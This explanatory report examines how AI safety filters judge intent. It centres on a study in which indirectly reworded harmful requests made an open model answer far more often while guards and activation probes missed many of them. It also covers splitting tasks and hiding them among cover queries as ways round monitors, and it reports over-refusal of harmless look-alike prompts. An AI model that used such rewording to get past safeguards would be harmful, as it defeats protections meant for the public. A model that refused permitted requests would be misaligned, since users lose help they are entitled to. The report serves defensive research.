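# Whether abstract or generalized requests defeat AI safety filters that judge intent

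## How safety filters judge intent, and four ways a request can hide it

An AI safety filter is any mechanism an AI service uses to decide whether to answer a request. Companies that offer large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, use filters to keep people from getting help with serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. Sometimes a filter can decide from the subject alone, but often the same request could serve a harmful or a legitimate purpose. Researchers call such requests dual-use. For example, a question about how intruders get into a certain kind of server may come from an intruder or from the person who looks after the server. To handle a dual-use request, a filter has to estimate what the user intends, often from the user's words alone.

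If a filter judges intent from a request's wording, rewording the request may change the verdict. A user might phrase the request vaguely, ask for something broader, spread it over several messages, or bury it among unrelated ones. A filter that handles one of these methods may fail on another, so they should be kept distinct even though all four could be described as making a request "more abstract".

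The quality of such filters now affects when companies release models. On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models, the most capable kind. The pause would last until Anthropic improved its misuse classifiers, which automatically label requests and answers as harmful or harmless. Amodei wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The passage does not specify whether they missed too many harmful requests or blocked too many harmless ones. Amodei also delayed training the next model by at least six weeks, but for different reasons. According to *Anthropic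 hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), these were to better protect the model's weights (its learned settings) from theft and to align it better with human intentions.

### What each layer reads

Current AI services check requests in several ways, and the checks do not all use the same information. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which came out shortly before the company's GPT-6 Astra model, lists refusals trained into the model, classifiers around it, and offline abuse detection. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report from July, describes in more detail how these checks work together.

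Refusal training works on the model itself. The provider trains it on examples until it declines requests that the provider judges harmful and answers the rest. For biology, OpenAI drew the examples from real traffic and from synthetic conversations based on threat scenarios, and kept this training separate from the training of its classifiers so that the two would be less likely to make the same mistakes. The model has the whole conversation in front of it when it decides. What it learns to look for there is, traditionally, intent: Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe OpenAI's earlier method as teaching a model to comply fully or refuse outright according to the intent that the prompt implies. (OpenAI has since moved towards judging the answer.)

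A guard is a separate model that reads a request or an answer and labels it safe or unsafe. A guard on the request can act before the model answers, but it has to predict what the answer would contain. A guard on the answer can check the text that would reach the user, though that text can be hard to interpret without the question. Anthropic used to run one of each. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the pair with a single guard that reads the request first, then reads the answer together with the request as the model writes.

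Running a second language model over every exchange is expensive. A cheaper alternative is a probe, a small classifier that reads the first model's activations, which are the numbers the model already computes as it processes each word or fragment of a word. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best probes roughly matched full language-model classifiers at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending the uncertain cases, about 8%, to a language model lowered the error rate further, though the margins of error were wide. This work informed the probes that Google now runs on its Gemini models.

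Because a probe scores every fragment of an exchange, its score should rise on a harmful request, fall if the model refuses, and rise again if the model then starts to help. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built such a probe for a model from the company Reflection AI. It caught 93.1% of the harmful segments in test sessions, compared with 72.7% for a language model that read the text. They set both to flag at most 5% of a deliberately difficult set of harmless sessions. The probe was trained on more than a million labelled segments, which may explain part of its lead.

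In GPT-5.6 these parts work in sequence. On the two larger models of the family, probes monitor the model's activations as it generates an answer. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the service pauses the output while a separate check reviews the content and either blocks the answer or lets it continue. Every conversation also goes through a fast classifier that detects only whether the topic is biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If it is, a slower model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, classifies the answer by threat type and blocks it if the risk is high. On a test set that OpenAI made deliberately hard, with many borderline cases, the full system caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology examples and 80.6% of the high-risk cybersecurity examples.

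Account review is the last and broadest check. When an account crosses a risk threshold, OpenAI may examine it more closely, first automatically and in some cases manually. Reviewers can look for repetition or escalation over time, and OpenAI can then restrict or ban the account. Accounts that OpenAI rates as higher risk also get a stricter version of the model, which refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests.

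### Wording as evidence

If a hospital's security engineer and a criminal send a chatbot the same sentence, a safety filter that receives only that sentence has no basis for treating them differently. It can at most estimate how likely harm is among all the people who would send those words. The differences between the two senders, such as their jobs, their earlier messages or who owns the network in question, are not in the text. Either sender can state a purpose, but the filter cannot check it.

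Probes have the same limitation. A model's activations may capture the meaning of a request better than a guard does, but the model computes them from the same text, so they contain no further facts about the user.

Relying on wording is reasonable up to a point, since people who announce a harmful aim are presumably more likely to have one than people who do not. But users control their wording and can easily change it. Even the researchers who build these systems find intent hard to label. Yuan and colleagues sorted prompts into benign, dual-use and malicious from the text alone, and they concede that the labels are partly subjective and that their classifier leaned towards "malicious". Cybersecurity may be the hardest area. Alfano and colleagues used a scheme in which writing a software patch is always harmless, stealing passwords is always harmful, and scanning a network is harmful only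 if the purpose is. Kramár and colleagues note that in real traffic, harmful prompts look very much like requests from people defending their own systems.

More context gives a filter better evidence of intent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests on self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals harmful intent, but the whole conversation can. OpenAI ran these tests with and without a safeguard called safety context, which combines warning signs from separate conversations. Judging a request together with earlier ones is called stateful monitoring. A provider can also verify who is asking. OpenAI lets security researchers and life-science organizations apply for trusted access, which permits some dual-use help that the default service blocks.

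### Four meanings of an abstract request

A harmless example illustrates the differences. Someone who has just learned that they have Parkinson's disease wants to know whether they may keep driving, but would rather the search engine didn't connect the diagnosis with them. The direct query would be "I have Parkinson's, am I still allowed to drive?"

They could ask indirectly how licensing offices usually view a driver with Parkinson's. This only implies the aim, but they need the same information, and a good reply would give them all of it. The request now has lower explicitness, the term Karne (2026) uses in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* for how directly the wording states the aim, whatever the user is asking for.

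They could instead make a generalized request and search for "medical conditions and driving licences". The results might be a long page on epilepsy, eyesight and diabetes with one line on Parkinson's, or none. The searcher loses some utility, meaning how much of what they wanted the results still provide, and has to fill the gap from their own knowledge or further reading.

To split the task, the person would search over a week for which illnesses a driver must report, what happens at a medical driving assessment, and how doctors grade a tremor. Each search looks ordinary, but someone who saw them all together could make a fair guess at the reason. Or the person could send the blunt query unchanged among cover queries about gout, train times and tomato blight, and hope that the search engine cannot identify the one that matters.

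These differences determine what counts as a failure when a request is harmful. If a harmful request passes because its wording is indirect, the filter has failed, since the user may get exactly the answer it exists to withhold. Karne found that softer wording alone makes a model more willing to answer and monitors less likely to flag a problem. But a filter that allows a generalized request and a correspondingly broad answer may have worked correctly, because the request never contained the specific, dangerous part. Whether any harm follows depends on how much the user can fill in alone, so the number of generalized requests that get through is hard to interpret without also measuring how useful the answers were.

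A user who splits a task can recover the utility by combining the parts. The evidence also remains, but it is spread across several messages, so a guard that reads one message at a time can't see it. Cover queries should have almost no effect on such a guard, because the real request still arrives in full and in plain words. They hinder observers who try to profile a person from a long record, such as a search engine or a provider reviewing an account.

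Real requests mix these forms. Vaguer wording often makes a request broader, so an experimenter trying to soften only the wording can easily soften the request too. Any study that claims to change only the wording must therefore show that the request stayed the same. Karne had two language models and two human annotators check this.

### Measuring a monitor

Here, "monitor" means any automatic check on a model's use, including guards and probes. Many monitors score each request and flag those that score above a threshold the provider chooses. Recall is the share of harmful requests that the monitor flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags. Lowering the threshold tends to raise both, so a recall figure means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

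The two studies' false-positive rates are not comparable because the researchers used different kinds of harmless requests. Karne set every monitor to flag 1% of 10,000 ordinary chatbot prompts, while Alfano and colleagues allowed flags on 5% of harmless sessions that resemble misuse.

A third number, AUROC, does without a threshold. The letters stand for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. The area has a simple meaning. It is the chance that the monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful request a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one:

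AUROC = P(score of a harmful request > score of a harmless request)

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect ranking. A monitor with a high AUROC can still miss many harmful requests. Suppose that half of the harmful requests score above every harmless one, and that the other half score above only 70% of the harmless ones. The AUROC is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85, which looks respectable, but at a threshold that flags 1% of harmless requests, the monitor misses half of the harmful ones.

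The false positive rate needs the same care, because harmful requests are rare. In this illustration, 100 out of 1,000,000 requests are harmful, which is a made-up number. The monitor has a false positive rate of 1%. Its recall is 55%, the figure Karne measured for one guard on indirectly worded requests that the model answered.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 55 | 45 | 100 |
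| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,054 | 989,946 | 1,000,000 |

The 55 correct flags sit among about 10,000 false ones, so roughly one flag in 183 is right. Better recall barely helps, because even if the monitor caught all 100 harmful requests, about 99 in 100 of its flags would still be wrong. Cutting the false positive rate helps far more. At a rate of 0.05%, there would be about 500 false flags, and one flag in ten would be correct.

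This arithmetic explains much about how providers build their systems. A first check can raise many false alarms if it only passes its flags to a better one. In one version that Cunningham and colleagues tested, the first stage sent about a tenth of all traffic to the second. Their final system flagged 0.05% of Anthropic's production traffic in a trial that ran alongside the live service. An earlier generation had refused 0.38% of traffic on the live service. When harmful requests are this rare, nearly all production traffic is harmless, so the share flagged is close to an upper limit on the false positive rate.

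Providers sometimes accept stricter filters that inconvenience legitimate users. OpenAI reports that the cybersecurity safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of that family, block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. It acknowledges the friction for legitimate users and lets them retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. Indirect wording makes this tradeoff harder because people often phrase harmless questions loosely, and a threshold low enough to catch an indirectly worded harmful request may also catch many harmless ones.

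## The same harmful requests in blunt and indirect wording

A provider setting a threshold needs to know how far a monitor's scores fall when a harmful request becomes less explicit. Karne measured this by writing the same harmful requests at three levels of explicitness and giving every version to both a model and the monitors that might protect it. Researchers already knew that rewording a request can change whether a model refuses it, but the earlier studies Karne reviews tested only the model.

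### Writing one request three ways

The requests came from Aegis 2.0, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, three public benchmarks that researchers use to test whether models refuse harmful requests. Claude Opus 5, a language model, rated each original request as indirect, direct or blunt, left it unchanged, and wrote the other two versions. An indirect request implies its aim, a direct one states it plainly, and a blunt one states it with nothing softened. Only 14 of the 647 originals were indirect, so the model wrote almost all of the indirect requests.

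To check that the request stayed the same, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether an answer to each new version would also satisfy the original, with the same goal and amount of detail. They also scored explicitness from 1 to 10, and Karne accepted a set only if the average score rose by at least two points at each step. Of the sets, 242 needed more than one attempt.

One of the judges had also written the versions, so the human check matters a good deal. Two annotators looked at 100 sets. One thought the three versions made the same request in 97 of them, the other in all 100. They picked the indirect version as the least explicit in 88% and 83% of the sets, but they often ranked the direct version as more explicit than the blunt one. They put all three in the intended order in only 38% and 33% of the sets, compared with 17% expected from guessing. The contrast between indirect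 wording and the other two is therefore fairly reliable, but the contrast between direct and blunt wording is much less so.

The requests leave out much of what providers worry about most. Karne began with 714 requests and dropped 67, including 29 that the rewriting model refused, mostly about biology. Only 37 of the remaining 647 concerned hacking. The main categories were harassment, violence, fraud, drugs and misinformation.

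The indirect versions also differ from the others in more than vocabulary. Some place the request inside a frame or add a pretext, which hides the harmful explanation and supplies an innocent one, so "explicitness" in this experiment covers both effects. Length is a smaller concern, because it alone cannot explain the results. The median length is 46 tokens (words or fragments of words) for indirect requests, 20 for direct ones and 32 for blunt ones. Length therefore fell and then rose from indirect to blunt, while the monitors flagged more requests at each step.

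### What the model answered

The main target was Gemma-4-31B-IT, a Google model that anyone can download. Karne sent it each version eight times, with its reasoning mode off and no system prompt (the standing instructions a product normally adds). A request counted as answered if at least one of the eight responses gave the harmful help.

Gemma answered 12 of the 647 requests (1.9%) in blunt wording, 71 (11.0%) in direct wording and 340 (52.6%) in indirect wording. The last figure is higher than a single attempt would achieve, because a request counted as answered if any of eight attempts succeeded. But the model that labelled the responses was stricter than the annotators about what counted as an answer, so it probably missed some. The rise appears in all three benchmarks, and in every category Gemma answered at least 37% of the indirect requests.

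For 344 requests, Gemma refused the blunt version all eight times but answered a softer version at least once. For 284 of these, it also refused the direct version every time and answered only the indirect one.

Karne tested whether indirect requests are simply milder, in which case Gemma was right to answer them. The test graded the answers against the original request, whatever wording had produced them. If the indirect versions had asked for something milder, their answers should often have failed to provide what was originally requested. Two automatic graders agreed that at least one answer was harmful for 297 of the 344 requests, or 86%. The annotators, who also saw only the original request, were harsher. One rated 198 of 198 answers as harmful and the other 194 of 200.

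This disposes of the objection for most of the flipped requests, though "harmful" has a modest meaning here. The annotators had to say whether a response gave the user what the request asked for in a usable form, and one of the automatic graders accepts computer code that contains errors. Neither test measures how much an answer would help someone cause damage. (A generalized request would be a different case.)

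A filter is right to give a vaguely worded question a lower score if students or novelists send it more often than they send the blunt version. Karne fixed the intent in advance, so the experiment can't measure that difference. But the answer is equally usable by anyone who receives it, and here it was usually the answer Gemma had withheld when asked bluntly.

### What the guards missed

Flagging a request that the model would have refused anyway adds little protection, but the usual way of scoring guards doesn't account for this. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026), for example, compared guards by F1, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. WildGuard, one of the guards Karne tested, averaged 88.0 out of 100 on five sets of labelled prompts, two of them from benchmarks that Karne also used. A prompt counts the same towards that score whether models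 would refuse or answer it.

Karne instead calculated recall separately for the requests that Gemma refused and those it answered. The guards read only the request. Karne set each guard's 1% threshold using ordinary prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and kept it the same at every level of explicitness.

| Guard | Flagged, indirect | Flagged, direct | Flagged, blunt | Recall on indirect requests Gemma refused | Recall on indirect requests Gemma answered | Missed, of the 344 flipped |
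|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 77% | 94% | 26% | 4% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 89% | 99% | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 74% | 76% | 63% | 55% | 153 |

The first three columns of figures are the strongest evidence because they compare different wordings of the same requests. Every guard flags more requests as the wording gets blunter. Meta's Llama Guard 3 catches 94% of the blunt requests and 4% of the indirect ones that Gemma answers.

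OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which reasons through a written policy before giving a verdict, is the filter least affected by wording. It still missed 153 of the flipped requests, about four in nine. Its figures are the least precise, because its scores are so close to the maximum that numerical noise decides some verdicts. Between 17% and 25% of requests get a different verdict from one run to the next. Karne used a majority vote over three runs, and another part of the paper gives the number of misses as 162.

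The gap between refused and answered requests is harder to interpret, because the two groups contain different requests at any one level. Gemma may answer the less serious ones, and the guards may reasonably flag those less often. To check this, Karne split the indirect requests into eight categories of harm. In every category, the four guards' pooled recall was higher on refused requests than on answered ones, by a factor of 1.13 to 1.88. Differences between categories, such as Gemma answering fraud requests and the guards catching violent ones, therefore can't fully explain the gap, but severity could still vary within a category.

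### A high AUROC and a low recall

The guards look much better when measured by AUROC. WildGuard has an AUROC of 0.96 on the indirect requests, yet it misses more than half of those that Gemma answers. At a 1% false positive rate, a request is flagged only if it scores higher than 99% of harmless prompts. Softer wording puts many harmful requests below that threshold, but they still score higher than most harmless prompts, which are plainly harmless, so the AUROC stays high. The AUROC also includes the requests that Gemma refuses, which are easier for the guards to detect.

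Changing the threshold for flagging requests confirms this. WildGuard misses 177 of the flipped requests at a false positive rate of 1%, 80 at 5%, and 39 at 10%. Its scores therefore contain information about indirect requests, but a provider would have to flag 100,000 of every million harmless requests to use it. The other guards improve less. At 10%, Llama Guard 3 still misses 272, and the four guards miss more than a third on average.

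The miss counts depend on which harmless prompts are used to set the thresholds. When Karne replaced WildChat with prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of real conversations, the same 1% rule required stricter thresholds. WildGuard's misses rose from 177 to 258 and Qwen3Guard's from 245 to 330. The ranking of monitors changed a little, but every monitor still did worse on the answered requests.

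Commercial hate speech filters have shown a similar split between AUROC and recall. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five of them in 2024. One test set contained implicit hate speech, which belittles a group without slurs or open threats. On this set, Perspective, a widely used service from Google's sister company Jigsaw, had an AUROC of 0.83 and wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless posts, but it missed 75.4% of the hateful ones. The five services missed between 33% and 75% of the hateful posts. On a set of longer, explicit comments, Perspective missed 20.9%. The two sets contain different posts, and some of the implicit ones were machine-written, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of wording, unlike Karne's. The audit also tested posts rather than requests for help.

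### The harm reading inside the model

Karne built a measure of how harmful a request looks inside Gemma, to test whether harmful requests still register as harmful there when the wording is soft. If they do, a probe could catch requests that a guard misses.

The method records Gemma's activations at the end of 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts from a separate dataset, then averages them within each group. The difference between the two averages is a direction in the space of possible activations. A new request's harm reading is its position along that direction. Karne expresses this reading in standard deviations of the readings for ordinary prompts. A reading of 2.1 is higher than the readings for 99% of those prompts.

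Among the indirect requests, those that Gemma refused had an average reading of 3.1, compared with 1.2 for those it answered. This difference is expected, since a model that refuses harmful requests should refuse the ones it registers as most harmful. Comparing different wordings of the same request is more informative. For the 344 requests that Gemma refused in blunt wording but answered in softer wording, the reading fell by an average of 3.8 standard deviations. A separate reading for refusal, built in the same way, also fell.

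The fall in this reading also weakens any monitor that relies on it. Latent Guard, one of the three internal monitors in the main test, is close to a simple threshold on the reading. With the threshold at 2.1, it caught 66% of the indirect requests that Gemma refused and 24% of those it answered. The other two monitors, probes that Karne trained on 3,000 labelled prompts, caught 21% and 22% of the answered requests. Each of the three missed between 259 and 270 of the flipped requests, more than every text guard except Llama Guard 3, although their AUROC on indirect requests ranged from 0.83 to 0.92.

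Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, reached a compatible result with a different method. They trained probes on older open models, each with one set of harmful prompts and one set of harmless prompts. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same sets, but they recognized only 0% to 43% of the prompts in two unfamiliar harmful sets. The team then replaced the harmful content in harmful prompts with something innocent, keeping the grammar the same. The probes still labelled 63% to 92% of these as harmful. Most of the false alarms went away when a language model rephrased the innocent versions. The probes had learned how harmful prompts in those datasets tend to be phrased.

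Neither study shows that probes must fail in this way. A probe can fit a single narrow dataset without learning anything deeper, and 3,000 prompts is a small number. Alfano and colleagues' more successful cyber misuse probe learned from far more data and scored the model's answers as well as the requests. Karne did not try training the probes on indirect requests.

### Pushing a guard towards bluntness

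The guards are language models too, so the same measurement can be made inside them. In Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, the harm reading of the flipped requests was 2.1 standard deviations lower for the version that Gemma answered than for the blunt version. But this reading accounts for only part of the guard's behaviour. Used alone as a monitor, it would catch 13% of the answered indirect requests, while the guard's actual verdict catches 26%.

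These findings are correlational. To test for a cause, Karne changed the guard's activations directly without changing the text, a technique known as steering. For half of the requests, Karne measured how Qwen3Guard's activations shifted from the indirect version to the blunt one, and averaged the shifts to get an "explicitness direction". Karne then took the indirect requests in the other half that Gemma had answered, and shifted the guard's activations in that direction as it processed them.

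The guard flagged 26% of the requests without a push, 57% with a fifth of the average shift, 91% with half the shift, and all of them with the full shift. Random pushes of the same size left the rate between 26% and 28%, so disturbing the guard does not by itself explain the increase.

Karne repeated the test with the harm component removed, because the result would be trivial if the explicitness direction simply contained the harm direction, as it might. Half the average shift now raised the flag rate to 57%, and the full shift raised it to 85%, while the harm reading barely moved. Karne also derived an explicitness direction from 450 harmless prompts, again rewritten at three levels of explicitness. The full shift along this direction raised the flag rate to 96% and the harm reading by 3.8 standard deviations. The guard's internal representations of explicitness and harm therefore overlap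 heavily.

Karne presents the steering result as consistent with the other findings, not as proof. The test covered only one guard, and removing one direction may not remove everything that guard represents about harm. It also steered only harmful requests, so it doesn't show how many harmless ones the guard would flag under the same steering. Retraining a guard on all three wordings is a more practical check, and it raised recall sharply but also increased false alarms somewhat.

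### Combining monitors

Providers often run several monitors, hoping one will catch what another misses. Karne tried all 21 pairs of the seven main monitors, flagging a request if either monitor flagged it. The best pair, WildGuard with gpt-oss-safeguard, reduced the misses among the flipped requests from 153 to 108. But the pair also flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts, compared with 1% for each monitor alone. When gpt-oss-safeguard alone is set to flag 1.8% of harmless prompts, it misses 116 of the flipped requests.

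For a fair comparison, the pair has to stay within 1%, so each monitor needs a stricter threshold. Under that rule, no pair beat the best single monitor. WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard together missed 163, and all seven monitors together missed 184. Averaging two monitors' scores beat the best single monitor for one of the 21 pairs, which missed 133.

Karne attributes this to a shared blind spot, since 15 of the 21 pairs missed the same requests more often than chance would predict. The paper's figures suggest that the stricter thresholds matter more. If the misses of WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard had been unrelated, the pair would have missed about 149 requests, barely fewer than the 153 that gpt-oss-safeguard misses alone. The overlap accounts for the pair's other 14 misses. So at such a low false positive rate, flagging every request that either monitor flags would have helped little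 even if the two had different weaknesses.

The finding does not extend to every combination, because all seven of Karne's monitors judged the request alone. The production system that Cunningham and colleagues describe starts with a probe and sends doubtful exchanges to a second stage, which combines a probe with a guard that also reads the answer. Of the four systems in their comparison, it had the fewest serious failures per thousand queries when attacked by human testers.

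### Other models and commercial services

Karne repeated the main test on Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. It answered 27 blunt requests, 114 direct ones and 482 indirect ones, more than Gemma at every level. So the effect of wording on the model is not limited to Gemma. In total, 470 refusals flipped to answers. Llama Guard 3 missed 422 of those requests, Qwen3Guard 293, WildGuard 229 and gpt-oss-safeguard 195. One automatic grader rated Qwen3-32B's answers harmful for 186 of the 195 requests that gpt-oss-safeguard missed. The gap in recall between refused and answered indirect requests was smaller than with Gemma, and almost zero for gpt-oss-safeguard. Karne did not repeat the internal readings or the probes on Qwen3-32B.

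Both targets are open models run without the protections of a finished product, and every request was a single message in English. Tests on commercial models had different results. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic generated 5,000 harmful prompts in each of 14 policy areas and reworded them to be less explicit. The model responded harmlessly to 99.18% of them. On the standard set, its rate was 99.64% across seven languages and 99.11% in English. The reworded prompts were all in English, and softer wording made no visible difference when only the English results are compared.

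Differences in how the two studies count harmful answers can't fully explain the gap with Gemma. Even if each of Anthropic's prompts were sent eight times, a failure rate of 0.82% per response would produce a harmful answer for at most about 7% of them, compared with the 52.6% that Karne found. One likely reason is better refusal training. Another is that Anthropic's prompts may have been less indirect. Anthropic doesn't separately measure how much less explicit the softened prompts were, and in the one harmful pair it published, the softened version's purpose is still obvious. Anthropic also wrote and graded the test itself.

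Results for a later release are more mixed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that reviewers found the model somewhat more susceptible than its predecessor to framings that make a harmful request seem legitimate. On the standard, unsoftened harmful requests, it responded harmlessly 94.67% of the time with no system prompt and 99.53% of the time with the one used on the company's own website. The grading was deliberately strict, but failures were still about ten times less frequent with the system prompt. Karne tested models without one, so a finished product built on Gemma might well refuse more of the indirect requests.

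Those figures exclude the separate classifiers that guard the live service. In a cybersecurity test with the safeguards on, the security company Gray Swan used an automated attacker, trained on many different strategies, to try to extract information on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions. According to Anthropic, the attacker obtained something useful on two of the 200, both dual-use. This is strong evidence that rewording does not easily defeat the whole system in cybersecurity, although the test does not show how much of the protection came from the classifiers and how much from the model's own refusals. Anthropic says it set these classifiers with a wide safety margin and expects them to block some harmless work.

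## Retraining a filter to ignore wording, and the false alarms it causes

If a guard gives a harmful request a lower score because the wording is soft, training it on softly worded harmful requests might fix the problem. Karne tried this on Qwen3Guard, which caught about a quarter of the indirect requests that Gemma answered. Retraining raised that share to around nine in ten, but it also made the guard flag harmless requests it had previously let through.

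### What each training set taught the guard

Karne divided the 647 harmful requests into 450 for training and 197 for testing, and kept all three wordings of each request in the same set so that no test request appeared in training in any form. The main test used the 105 test requests that Gemma answers when they are worded indirectly. After each round of training, Karne reset the threshold to flag 1% of ordinary WildChat prompts, as in the main test. Results for retrained guards are averages over three training runs.

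| Training data | Recall on indirect requests Gemma answered | Harmless requests flagged, original wording | Harmless requests flagged, indirect wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original guard) | 24% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Harmful requests in all three wordings | 98% | 0.7% | 16.1% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings | 89% | 0.8% | 1.1% |

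Karne raised the filter's recall from 24% to 98% by training it on indirect, direct and blunt versions of the same harmful requests. Training on the requests as the benchmarks word them, alongside ordinary harmless prompts, raised recall to 42%. Some of the improvement therefore comes from training on similar requests, whatever their wording.

That guard also flagged 16.1% of harmless requests when they were reworded indirectly, but only 0.7% of the same requests in their users' original wording. Every indirectly worded request in its training data was labeled "unsafe", so the guard had learned to treat indirectness as a sign of harm. Few real prompts seem to be worded like the rewrites, so a provider that checked only ordinary traffic would have missed these false alarms, which would affect the people who do write that way.

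Karne then had 450 harmless WildChat prompts rewritten at the same three levels of explicitness and used them in place of the ordinary harmless prompts. False alarms on indirect harmless requests fell to 1.1%, and recall stayed at 89%.

If a style of wording appears under only one label in the training data, a guard can use it as a shortcut, getting the right answer by recognizing the style without learning anything about the harm. When the same style appears under both labels, it no longer predicts the answer, so the guard has to use something else.

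The result also holds for Llama Guard 3, though the side effects were larger. Retraining it on harmful requests in three wordings raised its recall from 5% to 99%, but it then flagged 38% of harmless requests that were worded indirectly. Adding the harmless rewrites to the training data lowered recall to 91% and the false alarm rate on those requests to 1.3%.

These recall figures probably overstate how well the guards would do against real users. The same language model wrote the training and test versions, following the same instructions, so a guard could learn that model's way of being indirect. Karne therefore also tested the guards on 24 sets of harmful requests from other benchmarks. The original Qwen3Guard caught 44% of these on average, and the guard trained on both harmful and harmless rewrites caught 55%, a much smaller improvement than on the held-out requests. Of the 24 sets,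 21 are reworded versions of a single benchmark, SORRY-Bench, so this test is less varied than it sounds.

### Harmless requests that sound harmful

Retraining also made the guard start flagging harmless requests that contain alarming words, such as a programmer's question about how to "kill" a running program. The harmless rewrites barely reduced these false alarms. Researchers call it over-refusal when a model rejects harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones.

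The standard small test for these false alarms is *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), which has 250 safe prompts of ten types. Some use a word with two meanings, others use a figure of speech, and others ask about violence in a video game. The test also has 200 unsafe prompts, made with small edits to the safe ones, to catch models that answer everything. With its original system prompt, Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. Röttger and colleagues attributed this to "lexical overfitting", meaning that the model reacted too strongly to particular words.

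Karne ran the guards on the 250 safe prompts. The table also shows recall on the 24 unseen sets and separately on those that use persuasive framings, such as an appeal to authority.

| Training data | XSTest safe prompts flagged | Recall, all 24 unseen sets | Recall, persuasive framings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original guard) | 0.4% | 44% | 8% |
| Harmful, original wording | 13.7% | 46% | 12% |
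| Harmful, three wordings | 11.2% | 64% | 58% |
| Harmful and harmless, three wordings | 9.4% | 55% | 36% |
| The same, plus OR-Bench prompts | 8.3% | 44% | 4% |
| Harmful and harmless, three wordings, plus harmless requests with alarming words and a penalty (explained below) | 4.8% | 52% | 23% |

The guard trained on the original wording had the most false alarms, so the rewrites did not cause them. Karne attributes them to the same shortcut, in which the guard learned to treat alarming words alone as a sign of harm because the harmful training requests were full of them and the harmless ones had none.

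An obvious remedy is to add safe examples that sound dangerous. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) produced 80,000 such prompts for *OR-Bench* by having a language model rewrite harmful requests into safe ones that models might still refuse, then keeping those that a majority of three other models judged safe. About 1,000 of these form a harder subset. The benchmark also includes 600 harmful prompts to detect models that simply answer everything.

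Karne added 1,350 OR-Bench prompts, labelled safe, to the training data. XSTest false alarms fell by only about one percentage point, while recall on the unseen benchmarks dropped back to its level before any retraining. Recall on persuasive framings fell from 36% to under 4%. Adding the same prompts did more damage to the guard trained on original wording, which then caught under 4% of the indirect requests that Gemma answers, compared with 24% for the guard with no retraining.

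OR-Bench prompts tend to be indirect and close to a harmful subject, and all were labelled "safe". Harmful requests with a persuasive framing are often written similarly, so the guard learned to treat them as safe too. Mislabelled examples are unlikely to explain this, because Cui and colleagues estimate that only about 1.8% of their prompts are harmful, which would be roughly 24 of the 1,350.

Training on safe-labeled requests that contain alarming words at every level of explicitness worked better. Karne rewrote 450 such requests in three wordings, and training on them lowered XSTest false alarms from 9.4% to 6.8%. Using 1,500 requests made almost no further difference. Adding a penalty for scoring harmless training requests differently from the original guard lowered the rate to 4.8%, but recall on persuasive framings fell from 36% to 23%.

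The ordinary harmless requests also mattered. When Karne left them out and used only the harmless requests with alarming words, false alarms on XSTest nearly vanished, but the guard gave near-maximum scores to 7% to 11% of ordinary prompts. The threshold then had to be set so high that recall fell to 40%.

### Why correct labels are not enough

The same problem affects refusal training. In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) followed a reasoning model through safety training by reinforcement learning, which rewards safe behaviour. The reward was close to its maximum within about 40 steps, but over-refusal kept rising until about step 100. Because the reward could hardly improve further, it did little to correct the model. Their remedy resembles Karne's. They find the words in each harmful request that most affect the refusal, then have another model write harmless requests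 containing those words. Together with a measure against reliance on the chat format, this reduced over-refusal by more than 58%.

In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked why a model still refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, even after training on correct labels for them. In an older Llama 2 model, they found that training on different harmful requests changes the model in similar ways, so the effects add up. Learning to refuse a harmful request also involves changes similar to those for learning to refuse its harmless look-alike, so the combined effect makes the model more likely to refuse the look-alikes too. In plots of the model's activations, the two kinds of request are distinct at a middle layer but overlap more in later ones. Such plots reduce thousands of dimensions to a few, so the overlap may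 be partly an artefact.

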